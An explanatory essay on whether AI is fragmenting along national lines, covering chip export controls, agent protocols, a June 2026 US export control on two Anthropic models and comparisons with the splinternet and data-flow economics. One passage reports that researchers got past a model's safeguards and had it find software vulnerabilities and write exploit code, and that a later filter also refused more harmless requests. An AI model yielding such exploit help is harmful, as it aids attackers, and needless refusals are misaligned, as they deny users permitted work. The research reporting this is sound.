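The clearest division in AI hardware comes from export law. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have added country-by-country caps on chip exports and controls on model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May, saying it "stifled American innovation". In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its newest,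 to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department can also tighten controls privately by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has done this fairly regularly for chip sales to China.

Chinese developers have responded partly by using Huawei's Ascend chips, which are programmed with Huawei's CANN tools instead of Nvidia's CUDA. Code tuned for one kind of chip needs rewriting to run well on the other, which makes AI more expensive to build and maintain. Models can still cross borders, because a trained model is essentially a file of numbers, and PyTorch, the most common framework for running such files, works with both kinds of chip. An American can run a Chinese company's open-weight model on Nvidia hardware the day it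 is released.

The protocols that link AI agents are so far shared across national borders. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in November 2024, gives agents a common way to connect to outside tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different companies pass tasks to one another. Both companies later handed their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent began supporting Anthropic's protocol in 2025. A Chinese agent can therefore use the same protocol as an American database, although a national firewall or the database owner's terms may still keep them from connecting.

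### When a company withholds a model

In September 2024 Meta released Llama 3.2, a family of open-weight models, some of which could interpret images. Its licence gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the image-reading models, although Europeans could still use products that others had built with these models. Meta had announced that summer that it would withhold such models because European regulation was unpredictable. No EU authority had banned them, so this was commercial fragmentation.

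Companies also restrict models for security reasons. Before June 2026, Anthropic offered its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding software flaws, only to a short list of countries, companies and organizations. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) reports that Canada joined the list at the start of June.

### The June 2026 export controls

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was open to the public, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos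 5* describes this as the first known US export control on a particular frontier model.

According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the order to exclude foreigners. Geo-blocking would not have been enough, because the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, such as a Canadian in Boston. The company had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

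The government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote exploit code. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was slight because weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that an American export order could not withdraw. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the controls. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a White House official who told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". S&P Global (2026) reported that the controls went through no interagency review. The head of the export-control bureau told Congress that none was required.

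Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation against exports that might help foreign military intelligence. That regulation covers specific countries, including China and Russia, whereas the order covered every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this reach "without precedent".

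There was also doubt about whether anything had been exported. When someone abroad types a question into a chatbot, the model stays on its server and only an answer crosses the border. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked it. The government's best argument is that a rival can distil a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the regulations already deal with a similar risk in ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work back from a finished program to its source code, but giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States still does not count as an export. The Lawfare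 commentary was more favourable to the government and found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Foreign governments reacted mainly to their own dependence. A European Commission spokesperson said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a nation relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". The British MP Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government turned it off. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) found that centrist and far-right politicians in France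 and the Netherlands were all demanding AI under European control. The Commission had proposed a package to strengthen European chips, cloud services and AI earlier that month, so the episode strengthened the case for a policy already under way. Meanwhile, EU officials were negotiating for access with the White House rather than Anthropic, The Next Web (2026) reported.

The US government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organizations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. It had also promised the government early access to future models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant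 to national security. OpenAI had received no such order, but at the government's request it first released GPT-5.6 only to approved partners.

The letter lifting the controls reserves the right to reimpose them if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. It gives no criteria for that decision and no appeal procedure. European lawmakers questioned an Anthropic employee at a hearing on 14 July. They also discussed Europe's reliance on foreign AI at the hearing, according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

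## Does AI fragment as the internet did?

*China Daily*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, put the warning plainly in January 2026. AI could end up under "incompatible technical, legal and ethical frameworks", China Daily argued, just as internet rules had splintered. Written out as an argument, the warning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The internet fragmented.
2. Its fragmentation did harm.
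3. AI resembles the internet in the ways that matter.
4. So countries should bring their AI rules together.

### Did the internet fragment?

Milton Mueller, a professor at Georgia Tech, thinks the word "splinternet" misdescribes what happened. He points out in *Internet Fragmentation Exists, But Not In the Way That You Think* that the internet has always been a federation of separate networks, whose operators choose whom to connect with, which packets to admit and what to block. By that standard, it was fragmented from the start. But the networks all use the same protocols, and Mueller expects this to last because a network is worth more to each user the more people it reaches. A country that switched to an incompatible system would cut itself off from nearly everyone. China, Russia and Iran have all tried to develop national internets, and none of them broke the internet's technical compatibility.

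Mueller calls what states actually do "alignment". They force a global network to fit their territory by filtering content, requiring local data storage, keeping traffic inside their borders and favouring local suppliers. Democracies do it too, and Mueller thinks it destroys much of the value of a global network. He later told OpenCanada that territorial control of cyberspace "can never work", but that governments set off "destructive power struggles" by trying.

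In *On Centrality and Fragmentation* (2023), the network engineer Geoff Huston also found the internet's technical core largely intact. He reports that alternative DNS roots and blockchain-based naming systems have attracted very few users. Routing has minor gaps, so some networks can reach addresses that others can't, but people rarely notice because most of what they want comes from a nearby server. Huston gives as much space to the opposite danger, that a few giant companies have too much control over the internet. Eight content platforms account for more than 70% of its traffic.

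The evidence against Mueller concerns blocked and rerouted connections. *Misguided policies the world over are slowly killing the open internet* (Sullivan, 2023) points to China's blocking and to Russia's rerouting of Ukrainian connections through its own networks in the areas it occupied. China's 74-minute block of August 2025 and Russia's mobile white lists stopped most traffic. Mueller could reply that the machines on both sides still used the same protocols, so service could resume as soon as the filters let packets through, whereas a split in which each country had its own packet format might take years to undo. But while the filters are in place, shared protocols don't help someone in Dagestan who can't open a foreign website.

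The first premise therefore holds in a narrower form. The common protocols survived, but some governments used their control of the network to cut connections. Vittorio Bertola, of the software company Open-Xchange, gave a good reason for keeping the claim narrow at a 2023 session of EuroDIG, a European forum on internet governance. He described Google and Meta's threats to block services in Canada and South Korea over new taxes and regulation as a fight about money. If people call every such fight fragmentation, he argued, it will be harder to find allies for keeping the technical network whole.

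### What does fragmentation cost?

Blayne Haggart, of Brock University in Canada, objects in *Don't Fear the Splinternet* (2023) that differences between countries' rules are normal and often useful. He compares online platforms with banks. Banking is a global industry, yet countries regulate it differently because they want different things from it. Canada favours large, established banks and gives up some innovation for stability, while the United States accepts more risk. Canada's banks came through the 2008 financial crisis well, and Haggart concludes that variety can stop one country's mistakes from spreading to the rest. He wants an "interoperable patchwork" of national rules, with minimum terms that like-minded countries agree on.

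Haggart argues for regulation, which is easier to defend than disconnection. Canadian and American banks operate under different national rules and can still send each other money. His argument doesn't support a government that blocks foreign services, and the available economic estimates suggest that the difference between regulating and disconnecting matters a great deal.

Economists at the OECD and the World Trade Organization (WTO) produced those estimates for *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025). They assumed that complying with rules on sending data abroad makes exporting more expensive, but that rules that protect data can make customers more willing to buy.

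The effects on trade were estimated using a gravity model, a standard statistical model of how much pairs of countries trade. Requiring case-by-case official approval for data transfers, instead of allowing them with safeguards, would raise export costs by about 12% for data and information services, but by only 1.6% for computer equipment.

The benefit of trust was harder to measure, so they relied on a survey of 85 businesses in 32 economies, carried out in May and June 2022. On average, the businesses thought that the lightest kind of safeguards would raise their data management costs by 9.5% and their sales by 13.5%. The economists used the ratio between such answers to convert trade costs into gains from trust:

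change in sales from trust = change in trade costs × (reported change in sales ÷ reported change in costs)

They then put both effects into the WTO's model of the world economy, which uses 2017 data, and added survey estimates of the cost of local storage. The results are for hypothetical policies.

| Policy worldwide | Change in exports | Change in GDP |
|---|---|---|
| No rules on data flows | −2.12% | −0.91% |
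| Data flows freely, with safeguards | +3.60% | +1.77% |
| Rival blocs restrict flows to each other | −1.76% | −0.94% |
| All countries restrict flows to all others | −8.45% | −4.53% |
| Companies must keep a local copy but may send data abroad | +0.19% | +0.04% |
| Local storage and a ban on transfers, in finance, telecoms and IT only | −0.95% | −0.56% |

(The OECD's summary puts the GDP loss from rival blocs at "more than 1%", but the detailed results give 0.94%.)

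Haggart could accept much of this table. Without rules, customers lose trust, which costs the world about as much as splitting into rival blocs. Requiring a local copy of data costs almost nothing, and the small gain comes from countries that would relax stricter rules. The large losses come from stopping data at the border.

But the figures are rough. About a third of the businesses said they did not know what the rules would cost or bring in. The survey also asked about data management costs, while the formula applies the answers to trade costs. The model leaves out economies of scale and network effects, which some economists think could make protecting a domestic digital industry worthwhile. In the foreword, the OECD and WTO say they are not trying to measure the effect of current rules precisely. The 4.5% loss is therefore an estimate for an extreme case, not a measure of what internet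 fragmentation has already cost. GDP also leaves out what people lose when they can't read foreign news or call relatives abroad.

The rival-blocs scenario is closest to what people fear for AI. Its losses would fall mainly on richer countries. Lower-middle-income countries would gain about 0.2% of GDP, since many belong to neither bloc and could keep trading with both.

### How far AI resembles the internet

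The internet's packet format, addresses and DNS root gave it a shared core that could split. AI has little like this. Two hospitals can use models from different companies even if the models never exchange data. Developers in many countries share tools such as PyTorch and the Model Context Protocol, but a chatbot can work without either. Countries never had a single set of AI rules. Dividing AI would therefore mean losing some shared tools and access to some products, rather than breaking up one system. The comparison would be closer if people came to rely on AI agents that deal with one another across borders, and China and the United States then adopted incompatible protocols for them.

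Network effects are also weaker for AI. A chatbot can answer questions well even for the only user in a country, whereas a messaging app is useless to someone whose friends don't have it. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold suggest in *AI regulation* (2025) that dividing AI may therefore be less worrying than dividing social media. Dividing AI would still be expensive, because a company that has to build separate models for separate markets must recover the cost of each from fewer customers. The models may also be worse.

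If Mueller is right, network effects kept governments from breaking the internet's protocols. A government loses less by shutting out foreign AI than by breaking those protocols, so it has less reason to hold back. AI may therefore divide more easily than the internet did, even if each division does less damage.

Exporting countries also have much more power over AI than they had over websites. On the internet, the importing country usually does the blocking, as China and Russia do with their firewalls, although the certificate companies that left Russia were an exception. Importing countries can block foreign chatbots in the same way, but the United States, as an exporter, can withhold advanced chips, and its export order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two hosted models worldwide.

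The United States and China are now each organizing other countries around their own strengths. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries meant to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI technology. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the initiative as a non-binding declaration that adds no new chip policies to those already under way. China followed in July 2026 with the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which had 29 founding members. According to Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026), WAICO presents itself as a champion of emerging economies and draws on China's open-weight models.

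Those models make software much harder to divide than hardware. The economist Alicia García-Herrero argues in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) that governments can separate hardware supply chains, but a "porous software layer" makes complete separation impossible. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects that pass through a few factories and customs. A hosted model, like a website, is available only while users have a connection and the owner's permission. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the copies keep working even if the developer withdraws the model or the country loses its connection. *Sovereignty by Download*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, points out that users can adapt such models to local languages and run them without an enormous data centre.

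The Atlantic Council reports that the strongest open-weight models since 2025 have come from Chinese laboratories. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping urged other countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. García-Herrero's claim seems right for models that are already public, but it is weaker for future ones, because developers can stop publishing weights, and a country without enough advanced chips will struggle to run the largest models for many users or to train its own.

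### A different kind of harm

People who warn about fragmented AI rules often worry about something other than lost connections. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, worries about regulatory arbitrage, in which a company moves an activity to a place with weaker rules. In the university's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), he compares AI developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. If one country demands strict tests of advanced models and another does not, developers may move to the second. Governments might then compete to attract them by weakening their rules.

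Lancieri and colleagues describe how this worked with Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it successfully defended the copying as fair use. Europeans could use the resulting service, but EU copyright law did not apply to the scanning. AI developers may be able to do something similar. The AI Act requires them to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training outside the EU.

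A company gains from this kind of arbitrage only if it can still sell to customers in the stricter country, so the practice depends on an open market with uneven rules, whereas a splinternet is a closed market. The two harms can call for opposite measures. A country that blocked every foreign model would not have to worry about foreign developers avoiding its safety tests, but its people would lose access to those models. The internet's history therefore offers little evidence about the danger Marwala describes.

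There is also little evidence that AI developers relocate to avoid safety rules. Marwala names no developer that has moved to escape a safety test, and Lancieri and colleagues think that evasion is relatively rare even among digital companies, partly because governments can respond by extending their laws abroad. It is better documented that companies withhold products, as Meta did with its image-reading models in Europe. Companies might still relocate as safety rules become stricter.

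A more immediate problem is that small companies, unlike large ones, often can't pay lawyers to follow dozens of legal systems, even when the rules are compatible. An article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, argues that different AI rules could leave only large companies able to operate worldwide, which would reduce competition.

### Four ways it could turn out

Lancieri and colleagues treat regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government first regulates what happens in its own territory. Companies then comply, leave or move the regulated activity abroad. If they move it, the government can tolerate this or extend its law to conduct abroad. Over repeated rounds, the result depends mainly on how much governments disagree and how much companies lose by making different products for different places.

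| Outcome | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Adapting products is cheap, and governments tolerate some evasion | Consumer protection |
| Harmonization | Governments find their differences too costly and agree on common rules | Cooperation on merger reviews |
| Unilateral imposition, or "Brussels effect" | Companies apply one strict government's rules everywhere, and others don't object | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C after an EU law |
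| Fragmentation, or "splinternet" | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Content rules that drove Google and Meta out of China |

Retaliation can push countries towards fragmentation. Once several governments apply their laws abroad, a company may face conflicting duties that it can't escape by moving. The danger is greater when governments see AI as zero-sum. The United States restricts China's access to chips, China restricts access to its citizens' data, and American military experts discuss keeping American data from China. Each restriction gives the other side a reason to impose another. Governments may even accept worse AI at home if they think their rivals will suffer more.

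Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation, mostly among allies. Their framework, which they call "stylized", has no numbers, so readers can't use it to estimate how large a disagreement would move countries from one outcome to another. It also allows for mixtures of outcomes, which makes the forecast hard to prove wrong.

Their doubts about a Brussels effect contradict *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which predicted that if multinational AI companies adopted EU rules worldwide, they would lobby other governments to pass similar ones, because having paid to comply, they would want their competitors to pay too. So far the results are mixed. Anthropic applied its watermark worldwide after signing a European code, but companies have also lobbied against strict rules, and the EU itself has postponed most of its high-risk duties.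 Cheap requirements seem to spread more easily than expensive ones. Cost may also decide which rules poorer countries copy. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a developing country choosing between the European, Chinese and Indian approaches to data will care more about what they cost to adopt than about the quality of the rights they offer.

### Should countries harmonize?

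Advocates of common rules usually ask for less than a single world law. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) proposes harmonized regulations, along with safe harbours and reasonable penalties. Marwala thinks a global regulator is unlikely and prefers mutual recognition, under which a system that passed a trusted safety test in one country would not need to repeat it in another. He cites the Basel Accords, which partly aligned countries' banking rules. The accords complicate Haggart's banking example, because banks operate under some common international rules as well as varied national ones.

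*Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues for giving up on global governance. It says the rules that matter will increasingly emerge where people use AI, such as in banks deciding on credit, laboratories developing diagnostics and city governments setting budgets. The article covers AI adoption and sets aside chips and data centres. Within those limits the argument is persuasive. Hospitals in Brazil and Japan can follow different rules without much harm to each other. But if a developer releases a model that helps people break into computers, the victims may be in any country, and rules for each hospital or bank won't prevent that.

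Dangers that cross borders are the main reason to consider a central institution for AI. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked at how central institutions had fared in trade, the environment and other fields. They used "fragmentation" to mean a patchwork of international bodies, which can exist even where national laws agree.

They found that scattered bodies can work against one another. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged countries to use hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. Scattered bodies also hold more meetings than poor countries and civil society groups can afford to attend. A single institution reduces these costs and can have more authority. The WTO became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided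 measures that might conflict with trade rules.

Central institutions take a long time to build. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, and AI would change a great deal in eleven years. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and if it fails, it may block better attempts. It must also choose between strict rules and wide membership. Governments weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later withdrew.

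When several bodies compete, governments can choose the forum that suits them. Cihon and colleagues think this can help as well as hurt, since campaigners who were making little progress on landmines moved to a new forum and won a treaty there. They conclude that a well-designed central body could be worth having, but that a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommend watching whether the existing bodies learn to work together.

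The UN's two new AI bodies can't make rules, and the United States and China have each started their own group. Cihon and colleagues had warned that the underlying problem might be geopolitical, in which case a central institution would only give the same governments another place to disagree.
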